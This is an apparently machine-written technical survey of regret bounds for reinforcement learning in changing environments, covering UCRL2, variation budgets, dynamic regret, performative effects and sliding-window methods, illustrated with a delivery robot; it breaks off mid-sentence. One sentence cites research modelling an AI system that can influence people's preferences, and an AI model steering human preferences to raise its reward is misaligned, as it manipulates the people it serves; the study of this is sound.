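# Regret bounds for model-based reinforcement learning in drifting environments

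## How a learned model is corrected when the world stays the same

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. A model-based learner estimates from experience what each action leads to, computes the best course of action for that estimate, and revises the estimate as new observations come in. Much of the theory assumes that the environment never changes, but real environments often do. *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Gajane and Auer, 2019) gives the example of a website that chooses which advertisements to show. Fixed probabilities and rewards describe this website badly because its visitors are a mixed group and the payments depend on outside events.

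A regret bound is a proven limit on how much reward a learner loses compared with someone who knew the world from the start. In a changing world, the limit has to depend on how much the world changes. This report covers the unchanging case first because the main methods for drifting worlds modify an algorithm from that case and reuse most of its proof.

### A robot with two routes

The standard description of such a world is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. In the formulas below, S stands for how many states there are, A for how many actions, and T for how many steps the learner takes.

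Suppose a robot carries parcels between two states, a depot and a customer's door. In each time step at the depot, it tries either a tunnel or a bridge. It reaches the door with probability 0.8 through the tunnel and 0.5 over the bridge; if it fails, it ends the step back at the depot. At the door, it hands over a parcel, earns a reward of 1 and returns to the depot. No other step earns a reward.

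A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every state, and its average reward is the reward it earns per step in the long run. If the robot uses the tunnel, a delivery takes an average of 1.25 attempts plus one step at the door, so it earns a reward of 1 every 2.25 steps, or 0.444 per step. If it uses the bridge, it needs 3 steps per delivery and earns 0.333 per step.

The diameter D is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the best policy for that trip. For the robot, this trip is from depot to door, so D = 1.25. A learner that tries a bad action may land in a bad state and need up to D steps on average to get out. If the robot could fall into a pit and never return, D would be infinite and the guarantees below would not limit its regret.

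The robot works without interruption. Another branch of the theory deals with work divided into episodes of a fixed length H. After each episode, the state returns to the start, as if somebody had carried the robot back to the depot.

Regret after T steps is T times the best possible average reward, minus the reward the learner collected. Suppose the robot tries the bridge 400 times and delivers 200 parcels in about 600 steps. It would have delivered about 267 in the same number of steps through the tunnel, so its regret is about 67. Any learner that starts without knowing its environment has some regret, but its regret should grow more slowly than T, so that the loss per step tends to zero. Theorists usually state the growth in Õ notation, which leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. For example, 34·√(T·log T) is Õ(√T).

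### UCRL2 step by step

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced UCRL2, short for upper confidence bounds for reinforcement learning. The learner is told only which states and actions exist. It works in planning phases, keeping to one policy during each. Jaksch and colleagues call these phases episodes, but they have no fixed length and the state does not reset between them.

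1. For every pair of a state and an action, the learner counts how often it has taken that action in that state. Call this count N.
2. It estimates the transition probabilities by the observed frequencies, written p̂, and the mean reward by the observed average.
3. It forms a confidence set: all MDPs that the data have not ruled out. A candidate with transition probabilities p̃ belongs to the set if, for every pair, the differences between p̃ and p̂, added up over all next states, come to no more than √(14·S·log(2At/δ) / N). Here t is the current step and δ the accepted risk of error. A similar condition applies to the rewards.
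4. Among all MDPs in the set and all policies, it looks for the combination with the highest average reward.
5. It follows that policy until, for some pair, the count within the phase equals the count before the phase. The total for that pair has then doubled, and a new phase begins.

The radius in step 3 shrinks as one over the square root of the count, so four times as many observations halve it. For a pair the learner has never tried, the radius exceeds 2, the largest value the sum of differences can take, so the learner cannot yet rule out any possibility.

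Extended value iteration carries out step 4 without searching through infinitely many models. It computes the value of each state over longer and longer horizons, as ordinary planning does. At each state-action pair, it also moves as much probability as the radius allows from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. For the robot at the depot, this raises the estimated chance of reaching the door by half the radius.

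The doubling rule in step 5 limits the number of replannings to S·A·log₂(8T/(S·A)). In a million steps, the robot replans no more than 83 times.

### How optimism removes errors

Planning with the most rewarding model in the confidence set is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains that the learner has no regret if its optimism is justified and soon finds out if it is not.

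Suppose the robot has made 4,000 attempts at the tunnel and 400 at the bridge, its observed success rates equal the true ones, it already knows the rewards, and δ is 0.05. The formula in step 3 then gives the highest plausible success rate for each route, and the planner picks the route with the higher rate.

| Step | Tunnel attempts | Bridge attempts | Highest plausible rate, tunnel | Highest plausible rate, bridge | Choice |
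|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,800 | 4,000 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.98 | bridge |
| 8,400 | 4,000 | 800 | 0.95 | 0.84 | tunnel |
| 59,000 | 32,000 | 800 | 0.86 | 0.87 | bridge |
| 60,000 | 32,000 | 1,600 | 0.86 | 0.76 | tunnel |

At step 7,800 the planner sends the robot to the bridge, although the bridge has the lower observed rate. The robot has seen little of the bridge, so the optimistic model puts its rate at 0.98, though the true rate is 0.5. The visit provides observations that lower this estimate. Much later, when the tunnel's range has narrowed, the bridge gets one more trial. After that, the bridge's highest plausible rate is below the tunnel's true rate of 0.8. Only the slowly growing logarithm in the radius can raise it above 0.8 again, which takes more than ten million steps. The robot can reject the bridge even though it still knows the bridge's rate only to within about 0.26.

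### What the errors cost in total

Jaksch and colleagues turn this pattern into a bound for every MDP with finite diameter. As long as the true world lies in the confidence set, the best model in the set is at least as rewarding as the true world, apart from a small computing error. The learner's loss during a phase is therefore no larger than the gap between the reward the optimistic model predicted and the reward received. The learner can lose much only where its model is much too favourable, and while there it collects data that help correct the model.

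The gap at a single visit comes mainly from transitions, because the model leads to better states than the world does. No state can be better than another by more than D, since the learner could get from the worse one to the better one in at most D steps on average and lose at most 1 in reward per step. The optimistic and the true probabilities both lie within one radius of the estimate, so they differ by at most two radii. Together these facts limit the transition error at one visit to D·√(14·S·log(2AT/δ) / N).

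Over a pair's N visits, the terms 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N add up to about 2√N, so the pair's total grows only as the square root of its visits. The exact constant is a little larger because the learner doesn't use new data until the next phase. The total over all S·A pairs is largest, of order √(SAT), when the T visits are spread evenly. Multiplying by D·√S gives D·S·√(AT). The other losses, such as those from random variation in the draws and from switching policies, are of smaller order.

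The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after any number of steps T is at most

34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)).

Dividing by T shows that the loss per step tends to zero. A companion result shows that the learner spends at most 34²·D²·S²·A·log(T/δ)/ε² steps in phases whose average loss exceeds ε. This bound grows only logarithmically with T, and in this sense each error causes loss only a limited number of times in a fixed world.

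The constants in the bound are very conservative. For the robot, the bound at step 60,000 is about 110,000, more than any robot could earn in that time, while the 1,600 bridge attempts in the table reduce its reward by only about 270. The bound guarantees a loss below 0.01 per step only after about seven billion steps. Part of the difference arises because the square-root bound covers the worst case over all MDPs. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for a given MDP in which the best policy beats the second best by a gap g, expected regret grows only as D²·S²·A·log(T)/g, and the robot's gap of 0.111 is large. Such bounds are useful for showing how regret scales, but this scaling no longer holds under drift.

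No algorithm can do much better than square-root regret in the worst case. Jaksch and colleagues construct a world similar to the robot's, with a poor state, a rewarding state, and many actions that lead from the poor state to the rewarding one with the same small probability, except for one action that is slightly more likely to do so. Finding that action takes so many trials that every learner has an expected regret of at least 0.015·√(DSAT). This left a gap of a factor of √(DS) between the lower bound and the bound for UCRL2. In *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, Boone and Zhang (2024) closed the gap, up to logarithms, with an algorithm that runs in reasonable time and needs no advance knowledge. Their bound replaces D with the greatest difference that the starting state makes to total reward under the best policy, which is never larger than D. For the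 robot, it is 0.56 instead of 1.25. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the best possible order of regret in the episodic setting is √(HSAT).

The doubling rule makes each spell on the bridge longer than the last, which these totals don't show. In the table the first spell lasts 400 attempts and the second 800, and a third would last 1,600. Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, observed the same lengthening in experiments. They proved that for UCRL2 and related algorithms, the regret counted from the start of a late exploratory phase grows in proportion to time, the worst possible rate. Their replacement rule ends phases sooner, which makes this growth logarithmic and mostly preserves the overall guarantees. In a fixed world the long spells are a minor problem because they also become rarer. They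 are a bigger problem when the world changes, because the learner replans so seldom.

### When the tunnel deteriorates

Suppose the robot has made a million attempts at the tunnel and has just begun a new planning phase. The plausible range for the tunnel's success rate is 0.79 to 0.81, which contains the true rate of 0.8. Then the tunnel begins to silt up, and over the next 200,000 attempts its success rate falls evenly from 0.8 to 0.4, by two millionths per attempt. Once it drops below 0.5, the bridge is the better route.

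At the end of the decline, the estimate is 0.77 because the million old outcomes still dominate the average. The plausible range is 0.76 to 0.78, far from the true value of 0.4. In a fixed world, the probability that the true MDP lies outside the confidence set at step t is at most δ/(15·t⁶), which at this point is less than one in 10⁴⁰.

The robot does not replan yet either, because the tunnel's count must first reach two million. By then, with the rate steady at 0.4, the estimate has fallen to 0.62. The planner then gives the bridge three more trials, of 1,600, 3,200 and 6,400 attempts, after which the bridge's highest plausible rate is 0.60, below the tunnel's 0.63. The robot therefore returns to the tunnel, and the doubling rule keeps it there for two million attempts. It delivers 800,000 parcels in those attempts, compared with about 933,000 if it had used the bridge.

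Optimism worked here, because the model overrated the tunnel and the robot therefore went there and collected data. But the argument for UCRL2 also needs every observation of a state-action pair to come from the same probabilities. The radius covers only sampling error, which shrinks with more data. It doesn't account for observations made before the tunnel changed, and having more of these narrows the range without making it more correct. Ortner and colleagues therefore add a term to the radius for the amount of change. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, also attribute the failure to UCRL2 planning from its entire history, part of which is obsolete.

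An improvement can also do harm if the robot doesn't notice it. If workers repaired the bridge to a success rate of 0.95 while the tunnel stayed at 0.8, the robot's upper bound for the bridge, based on its old data, would still be 0.79, and it would not try the bridge for millions of steps.

Jaksch and colleagues already proposed restarting UCRL2 at intervals to handle worlds that change a limited number of times. Judging any such remedy requires a new benchmark, because regret was defined against a single best average reward, and the best average reward now differs from step to step.

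## How change in the environment and loss of reward are measured

A regret bound for a drifting environment requires a measure of change and a measure of lost reward. Most authors measure how much the mean rewards and transition probabilities change.

### Variation budgets and the number of changes

Let r_t(s,a) be the mean reward for action a in state s at step t, and p_t(s′|s,a) the probability that the next state is s′. Ortner and colleagues measure the variation in rewards and in transitions by two sums over time:

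V_r = Σ_t max over (s,a) of |r_{t+1}(s,a) − r_t(s,a)|

V_p = Σ_t max over (s,a) of Σ_{s′} |p_{t+1}(s′|s,a) − p_t(s′|s,a)|

Here t runs from 1 to T − 1. The inner sum in V_p is the L1 distance, which UCRL2 also uses for its confidence sets. At each step, V_p adds only the largest such distance over all state-action pairs. With rewards between 0 and 1, a single step adds at most 1 to V_r and at most 2 to V_p.

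A variation budget V is an upper limit on V_r + V_p. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) introduced such budgets in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*. A multi-armed bandit is an MDP with a single state, so only its rewards can change. In episodic settings, as in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the sums measure change from one episode to the next, so a tunnel that floods at the fifth step of every episode adds nothing. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) gives a budget for continuous systems, which measures change by the distance between functions instead of probabilities.

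The other common measure is the number of changes L, which is the number of steps after which anything in the environment changes, regardless of the size of the change. An environment is piecewise-stationary if it stays constant between a limited number of abrupt changes. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, instead use L for the number of constant stretches, which is the number of changes plus one.

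### Three worlds of 10,000 steps

Suppose the robot's bridge now has a constant success rate of 0.7, while the tunnel's rate moves between 0.9 and 0.5. When the tunnel's success rate falls by 0.4, its failure rate rises by 0.4, so the L1 distance is 0.8. Rewards do not change, so V equals V_p.

| How the tunnel changes | V | L |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, even decline from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.8 | 9,999 |
| One jump from 0.9 to 0.5, halfway through | 0.8 | 1 |
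| A switch between 0.9 and 0.5 every 100 steps | 79.2 | 99 |

V and L rank these worlds differently. V is the same for the decline and the jump, and 99 times as large for the switching world. L is largest for the decline, and a bound that grows with L gives no useful limit on regret there. L is better suited to worlds with a few large changes, and V to those with many small ones.

V also doesn't measure when the changes happen. Besbes and colleagues illustrate this with two bandits that have the same budget of 3. In one, the rewards vary over the whole period, and in the other they use up the budget in the first third and then stay constant.

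A switch back to an earlier condition adds its full size to V. In the switching tunnel, the robot has met both conditions within 200 steps, but every later switch still adds 0.8. If the robot knew the period, it could treat its position in the 200-step cycle as part of the state, and the world would then be an ordinary fixed MDP with V = 0. However, this would raise the number of states from 2 to 400 and make the diameter at least 200, and both quantities enter the bound for UCRL2.

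Changes in places the learner never visits also count toward V. Suppose there is also a ferry whose success rate alternates between 0 and 0.4 at every step. The bridge is always better, so the robot never has a reason to take the ferry, but the ferry alone raises V to about 8,000. Some bandit research avoids this with measures that depend on the learner's past decisions. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025) counts a shift only when none of the options the learner has sampled remains safe. However, a bad algorithm can trigger such a shift in a world that never changes, so the measure partly reflects the quality of the learner.

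Neither V nor L measures the computation that a change requires. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (2023) proves that keeping the solution up to date is computationally intractable even when a change affects a single state-action pair and alters the probabilities of just two next states.

### From a changed model to a changed reward

V describes the model, but the learner cares about reward. Let ρ*_t be the best average reward that any policy could earn if the environment stayed forever as it is at step t. Ortner and colleagues prove that the step-to-step changes in ρ*_t add up to at most

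V_r + D·V_p,

where D is an upper limit on the diameter at every step.

Suppose the policy that was best before a change is run after it. Its mean reward at each step differs by at most the change in rewards. The new transitions may also lead to less valuable states, but the values of any two states differ by at most D, so this lowers the average reward by at most D times the L1 distance between the old and new transition probabilities. The best average reward therefore falls by at most the sum of these two amounts. The same argument with the two environments swapped limits a rise, and summing over time gives the theorem.

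For the tunnel's jump, D is 1.43 and the bound is 1.14, but the best average reward falls only from 0.474 to 0.412, because the robot can move to the bridge. The bound needs the factor D because a small change in a small probability can change the average reward a lot. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it works, and at each step breaks down with probability 0.01 if it is working and returns to work with probability 0.01 if it is broken. It works half the time. If the probability of returning to work rises to 0.02, it works two thirds of the time, and the average reward rises by 0.167. V_p is only 0.02, a fortieth of its value for the tunnel's jump, but D is 100. Ortner and colleagues point to an earlier example showing that the bound is the best possible.

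One could also measure drift directly by the changes in ρ*_t. Ortner and colleagues prefer V_r and V_p because the learner has no direct access to the average rewards of policies. A measure based on ρ*_t can also miss important changes, since ρ*_t would stay the same if the tunnel and the bridge exchanged their success rates, although the best policy would be different. Wei and Luo require a measure at least as large as the greatest change in the reward of any policy. For the tunnel's jump, that change is 0.14, which is what a robot loses by staying with the tunnel.

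### Three benchmarks for lost reward

The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) calls the choice of a benchmark for a changing world the comparator problem.

Static regret keeps the benchmark of the fixed world, the best single policy for the whole period. Dynamic regret is the usual answer for drifting worlds. In the form that Cheung and colleagues use, it is

Σ_t (ρ*_t − expected reward at step t),

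so the benchmark is the sum of the momentary optima. The following table gives the approximate number of parcels delivered in each of the three worlds.

| World | Tunnel only | Bridge only | Sum of momentary optima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decline | 4,090 | 4,118 | 4,278 |
| One jump | 4,035 | 4,118 | 4,427 |
| Switch every 100 steps | 4,035 | 4,118 | 4,427 |

Always taking the bridge is the best fixed policy in all three worlds, so a robot that does this has a static regret of zero. In the switching world, however, it delivers about 310 fewer parcels than the dynamic benchmark because it never uses the tunnel while the tunnel is good. If the switching continues, this loss grows in proportion to time, by 0.031 parcels per step.

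An experiment in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) shows how the static benchmark can make a learner look better than it is. A program learned how much weight to give each of five agents whose quality changed suddenly, gradually or in a recurring pattern. The recurring pattern looked easiest when regret was measured against the best fixed weighting, because the oscillation averaged out. Slow learning rates also had the lowest regret by this measure, and the paper recommends them when the drift pattern is unknown. This advice suits a learner that has to match a fixed weighting, but the experiment did not test how well slow learning tracks changes in the agents' quality.

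Some benchmarks fall between the two extremes. *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit* (2022) lets the benchmark change its choice a limited number of times. In the robot's jump world, one change of route raises the benchmark from 4,118 to 4,427. In the switching world, one change adds only about 6 parcels, and the full gain requires 99 changes.

The third benchmark is the best time-dependent policy, chosen with full knowledge of future changes. Ortner and colleagues define regret against it. Its total reward can differ from the sum of momentary optima because the state carries over between steps. Suppose both routes always succeed, so the robot is at the door every second step, and the customer pays only on even-numbered steps. The best average reward is 0.5 with payment and 0 without, so the momentary optima add up to 2,500 over 10,000 steps. A robot that starts at the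 depot is at the door on every even step and earns 5,000, while one that starts at the door is there only on odd steps and earns nothing, whatever it does.

Cheung and colleagues limit the first kind of gap. Their Proposition 1 states that the best time-dependent policy exceeds the sum of momentary optima by at most

4(D + 1)·√((V_r + 2D·V_p)·T),

provided that T is at least V_r + 2D·V_p and this sum is positive. They prove it by cutting the period into windows of W steps. In a fixed world, no policy can beat the best average reward by more than 2D in total, however long it runs, since its only advantage is a good position. This advantage can recur in each window, which makes a total of order D·T/W. Within a window, the environment may also move away from its condition at the start, which adds at most 2W·(V_r + 2D·V_p) over all windows. Short windows increase the first total and long windows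 the second. A window of about √(T/(V_r + 2D·V_p)) steps balances them.

For the slow decline, the limit is about 1,470 parcels, a third of the benchmark. If the same decline took a million steps, the limit would be about 3.4 percent of the benchmark. Cheung and colleagues justify using the sum of momentary optima on the grounds that this gap is smaller than their bounds on dynamic regret. The sum is also easier to analyse because it splits into separate intervals. The proposition does not limit the gap in the opposite direction, as in the example of the robot that starts at the door. Ortner and colleagues put the difference between the two notions of regret at order L·D when the environment changes only L times, so the choice between them matters little when changes are rare.

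### Low regret on every interval

A learner can also aim for low interval regret, which means low static regret on every stretch of consecutive steps, measured against the best fixed choice for that stretch. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, study it in online convex optimisation, where the learner picks a point from a convex set in each round and then incurs a loss that depends on it. For convex losses, the best algorithms keep the regret on every interval to about the square root of its length.

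The robot that always takes the bridge fails this criterion in the jump world, where the tunnel would have delivered about 310 more parcels in the first 5,000 steps, far above √5,000 ≈ 71. In the switching world, the robot meets the criterion on every interval, although its dynamic regret grows in proportion to time. It falls behind by only about 6 parcels in each 100-step stretch when the tunnel is good, below √100 = 10, and regains them when the tunnel is bad. The tunnel switches so quickly that the robot can meet the criterion without adapting to the changes.

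Many researchers expected optimal interval regret to imply optimal dynamic regret automatically. An older reduction supports a version of this when the comparators are the momentary optima. It divides the T rounds into intervals of W rounds each. The interval regrets add up to about T/√W, and using a fixed comparator within each interval adds about W·V in total, where V measures how much the loss functions change. Choosing W = (T/V)^(2/3) gives dynamic regret of order V^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

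Wang and colleagues show that limiting regret on every interval to the order of the square root of its length does not guarantee the best possible dynamic regret when the comparator may be any sequence of points. Change is measured by the length P of the path the comparator travels, and the best possible dynamic regret over T rounds is of order √(T(1 + P)). They construct linear losses on a ball and decisions that satisfy the square-root limit on every interval but have dynamic regret of at least order P^(2/5)·T^(3/5). With P = 1, this grows as T^0.6 instead of T^0.5. Dividing the path into short intervals leaves too many regret terms to add up, and on long intervals a fixed point follows the curved path too poorly. For linear losses on sets with flat sides, the square-root limit does guarantee the best possible order.

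They also restore the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors, by running an interval-regret algorithm on an enlarged ball with modified losses and projecting each decision back into the permitted set. MDPs add the difficulty that a poor decision can leave the learner in a poor state for later steps.

### When the learner or other agents cause the change

V limits how much the environment changes, but the theory also assumes that the learner doesn't cause the change. Cheung and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities vary independently of the policy, and in Wei and Luo's framework all reward functions are fixed in advance. Under these assumptions, the robot's actions can affect its position but not the condition of the tunnel. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) calls drift endogenous if the learner's actions influence how the environment evolves, and exogenous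 if only outside factors do.

Suppose the tunnel wears with use and recovers with rest, so that its success rate is 0.9 minus 0.4 times the share of the robot's recent attempts that went through it. If the robot sends half its attempts through the tunnel, both routes succeed with probability 0.7. It delivers about 4,118 parcels in 10,000 steps, and its dynamic regret is zero because the routes are equally good. If it sends only a quarter through the tunnel, the tunnel's success rate rises to 0.8 and the overall rate to 0.725. It delivers about 4,203 parcels, but its dynamic regret is about 242 because the tunnel's success rate is always higher than the overall rate. The better policy has higher dynamic regret because the benchmark assumes constant use of the tunnel without the wear this would cause.

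Performative reinforcement learning studies such feedback. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of self-driving cars, which may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. If the environment responds smoothly to the policy, repeated retraining with a suitable penalty term converges to a stable policy, meaning one that no longer changes when it is retrained in the environment it produces. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a stable policy can be worse than the best policy that accounts for its own effects. In the tunnel example, the even split is stable, but the one-quarter share is optimal.

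Rewards can depend on the learner as well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose preferences an AI system can influence, so the same transition has different values before and after the influence. The optimum at any moment then depends on which preferences are used to assign reward.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, give an example in which ordinary regret fails completely. They pick an action that the learner has some probability of choosing in the first round. If the learner chooses it, every action has a loss of 1 in every later round. Otherwise, every loss is 0. Since all actions are equally bad after that choice, the learner has zero regret even against the best action in each round. The environment changes only once, so L is 1, yet the learner incurs a loss of T − 1 that a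 different first choice would have avoided.

Arora and colleagues define policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with the loss another sequence of actions would have incurred if the environment had reacted to that sequence. They prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret in every reactive environment. If the environment's reaction depends only on the last m actions, the learner can limit policy regret by repeating each chosen action for a batch of τ rounds and learning only from the batch's average loss. After the first m rounds of a batch, the environment reacts to the repeated action alone, so earlier choices distort only m of every τ rounds. With this batching, an algorithm with ordinary regret of order √T has policy regret of order T^(2/3).

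*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends the first-choice example to games with states. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) again assumes that the opponent has bounded memory, meaning its response stops changing once the learner has kept the same policy for m episodes.

Other agents can also make learning impossible by changing the environment too much. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) constructs a lock with a secret code of H binary choices. The learner earns the high reward only if all H choices are right. An opponent scrambles the transitions at random in every episode, so the learner cannot infer the code from the states along the way and has to guess all of it. Over K episodes, its regret compared with a fixed policy that knows the code is at least of order min{√(2^H·K), K}.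 For H = 20, regret is linear for about a million episodes, even though the comparison is only with a fixed policy. A variation budget excludes this case, because the transitions change in every episode and V grows in proportion to K.

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) proves regret of order √K over K episodes if the opponents reveal their policies after each episode and either the opponents or the benchmark choose from a small set of policies. If the opponents do not reveal their policies, learning can be hard even when both sets are small.

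A regret bound in terms of V is therefore of limited use for a learner that provokes reactions. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that capable systems provoke such reactions when they act among adaptive agents, and that stronger policies may cause larger shifts. V then depends partly on the learner's behaviour, so one cannot estimate it from a period when a different policy was in use.

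### Acceleration and near-ties

Even when drift comes entirely from outside, environments with the same total change can differ in difficulty. *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2026) describes a smoothly changing environment by three quantities. Length is the accumulated change in rewards and transitions, much like V. Curvature is the accumulated change in the speed of drift, which is large when drift accelerates or oscillates. The kink penalty grows when the best and second-best actions are nearly equal around a point where the best action switches.

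They work with discounted MDPs, in which a reward k steps ahead counts only γ^k times its amount, for some γ below 1. Their main theorem states that the optimal values of all state-action pairs move by at most

length/(1 − γ)² + curvature/(1 − γ)³ + kink penalty.

The tunnel's rate declines slowly at a constant speed, so it has no curvature, but there is a near-tie when it passes the bridge's rate of 0.7. If the tunnel's rate instead swung smoothly between 0.9 and 0.5, there would be both near-ties and high curvature.

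The theorem by itself does not show that curvature makes the optimum move further. Away from near-ties, the length term alone limits how far the optimum moves, as another of their results implies. Curvature matters because a learner updates its estimates only at intervals, and when drift speeds up, an estimate becomes outdated sooner than the recent past suggests. Near-ties can make the learner switch back and forth between actions, but a single wrong choice loses little reward. With the tunnel at 0.69, taking it instead of the bridge loses 0.0035 per step.

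Zhang and colleagues tested the description on a small artificial MDP with states arranged in a ring. The optimal values shifted more along paths with high curvature than along paths of similar length with little curvature. They then built a wrapper that estimates the three quantities from recent data and adjusts the settings of a standard learning algorithm. The wrapper lowers the learning rate when drift is fast or uneven, and slows some updates near ties.

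Under noisy drift, the wrapper raised the final return in all twelve combinations of four simulated control tasks and three algorithms. The gains varied widely. One algorithm's final return rose from 105 to 263 in a lunar landing task, while another's rose only from −84 to −80 in a two-link pendulum swing-up task. The baselines were the same algorithms with fixed settings, so these results do not show how the wrapper compares with methods that discard old data.

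## Forgetting old data: restarts, sliding windows and discounting

A learner in a drifting environment can keep its model current by forgetting old data. It can discard all its data at certain times and start again (a restart), use only the data from the last W steps (a sliding window), or give each observation less weight as it ages (discounting). *DARLING* (2026) notes that with all these methods, forgetting too much increases the variance of the estimates, while forgetting too little leaves them biased after a change.

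### How long the memory should be

If a learner estimates its model from the last W steps, the model's sampling error is of order 1/√W, like the confidence radius of UCRL2. If an error of this size reduces the reward at every step by a similar amount, the loss over T steps is about T/√W.

The window also holds observations from before recent changes. At any step, the current environment differs from the ones that produced these observations by at most the variation within the last W steps. Each change affects the estimates for W steps before the older data drop out, so over the whole run the stale data cost at most about V·W. Together,

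loss ≈ T/√W + V·W.

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The two are equal when W = (T/V)^(2/3), and each is then V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), as is their total up to a constant factor. For T = 1,000,000 and V = 10, the window is about 2,154 steps and each term is about 21,500, or 0.02 per step. The next table shows how much the total increases when the window is ten times too short or too long.

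| Window W | Loss from sampling error | Loss from stale data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 215 | 68,100 | 2,200 | 70,300 |
| 2,154 | 21,500 | 21,500 | 43,100 |
| 21,544 | 6,800 | 215,400 | 222,300 |

The short window raises the total by a factor of 1.6 and the long one by a factor of 5.2. The loss from stale data grows in proportion to W, whereas sampling error falls only as 1/√W, so when V is uncertain it is better to err towards a short window. The total is smallest at a window of about 1,357 steps, where it is only 6 percent lower than at 2,154.

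If V stays fixed while T grows, the loss per step, (V/T)^(1/3), tends to zero. If the environment keeps drifting at the same speed, V grows in proportion to T and the loss per step stays constant. The drift would have to be eight times slower to halve that loss.

The window length also depends on the number of states and actions, because all state-action pairs share the window. For bandits with A actions, Cheung and colleagues multiply the window length by A^(1/3). No learner can improve on the exponents of V and T in the worst case, as a later section explains.

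The calculation also works for environments that change L times. Each change, whatever its size, can spoil about W steps, so L replaces V.

### Restarting UCRL2

Jaksch and colleagues apply this idea to UCRL2 in piecewise-stationary worlds. Nine changes in a million steps leave ten constant stretches, and the learner could restart every (1,000,000/10)^(2/3) ≈ 2,154 steps, which makes about 464 blocks. At most nine blocks contain a change, and even if the robot earned nothing in those, it would lose fewer than 20,000 parcels' worth of reward. In every other block the world is fixed, so the ordinary UCRL2 bound applies, and the loss grows with the square root of the block's length.

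This schedule requires knowing T in advance. Jaksch and colleagues therefore use blocks that grow over time. They restart at the steps

⌈i³/(L + 1)²⌉ for i = 1, 2, 3, …

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With nine changes, the restarts are about 65 steps apart around step 1,000 and about 6,500 steps apart around step 1,000,000. With probability at least 1 − δ, the dynamic regret is at most

65·(L + 1)^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·D·S·√(A·log(T/δ)).

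The proof counts every step in a block with a change as lost. In the worst case, the changes fall in the longest blocks, which together contain at most 7·(L + 1)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) steps. For the other blocks, the proof sums the UCRL2 bounds. There are at most (L + 1)^(2/3)·T^(1/3) blocks, and the sum of the square roots of their lengths is largest when all blocks are equally long. The summed bounds contribute the remaining factor of about 59.

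The method fails under gradual drift. The tunnel that declines slowly over 10,000 steps changes 9,999 times, so the schedule would restart at least once every three steps or so, and the robot would learn nothing.

### A sliding window for UCRL2

A restart discards recent observations along with old ones. Gajane, Ortner and Auer (2018) avoid this with SW-UCRL, presented in *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrarily Changing Rewards*. At the start of each planning phase, it counts visits and computes averages from only the last W steps. It then constructs confidence sets and plans optimistically as UCRL2 does. A phase ends when some state-action pair has occurred as often within the phase as in the window before the phase began.

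This last rule matters when the environment drifts. UCRL2 left the robot on the silted tunnel for two million attempts because the count from its whole history had to double before it could replan. In SW-UCRL, no count in a window exceeds W, so no phase can last longer than W steps. SW-UCRL also replans more often. Over a million steps with the two-state robot, the limit is 83 replans for UCRL2 and about 22,500 for SW-UCRL with a window of 2,154.

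For a world with L changes, the regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

2·L·W + 66.12·⌈T/√W⌉·D·S·√(A·log(T/δ)).

The first term accounts for the regret caused by changes in the environment. Observations from before a change leave the window after W steps, and a policy planned just before then can run for at most another W steps. Each change therefore affects at most 2W steps.

The second term covers sampling error. In UCRL2, the errors at successive visits to a state-action pair shrink as 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on. With a window they stop shrinking, because old visits drop out as new ones come in. Gajane and colleagues divide the run into batches of W to 2W steps and apply the square-root argument within each batch. Each batch contributes on the order of √(SAW), and there are about T/W batches, so the total is of order T·√(SA/W), before the factors for the diameter and the width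 of the confidence sets.

The bound is smallest at

W = (16.53·T·D·S·√(A·log(T/δ)) / L)^(2/3),

where it becomes

38.94·L^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·D^(2/3)·S^(2/3)·(A·log(T/δ))^(1/3).

This bound has smaller powers of D, S and A than the bound for restarted UCRL2. The improvement comes from choosing the window length according to these quantities, whereas the restart schedule of Jaksch and colleagues doesn't depend on them. Gajane and colleagues remark that a better restart schedule might also improve the older bound, and balancing the two sources of regret for restarts does give the same exponents. However, the best window length depends on the diameter D, which a learner normally doesn't know and UCRL2 itself doesn't require.

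The paper also limits how long it takes until the average loss per step is at most ε. The required number of steps is

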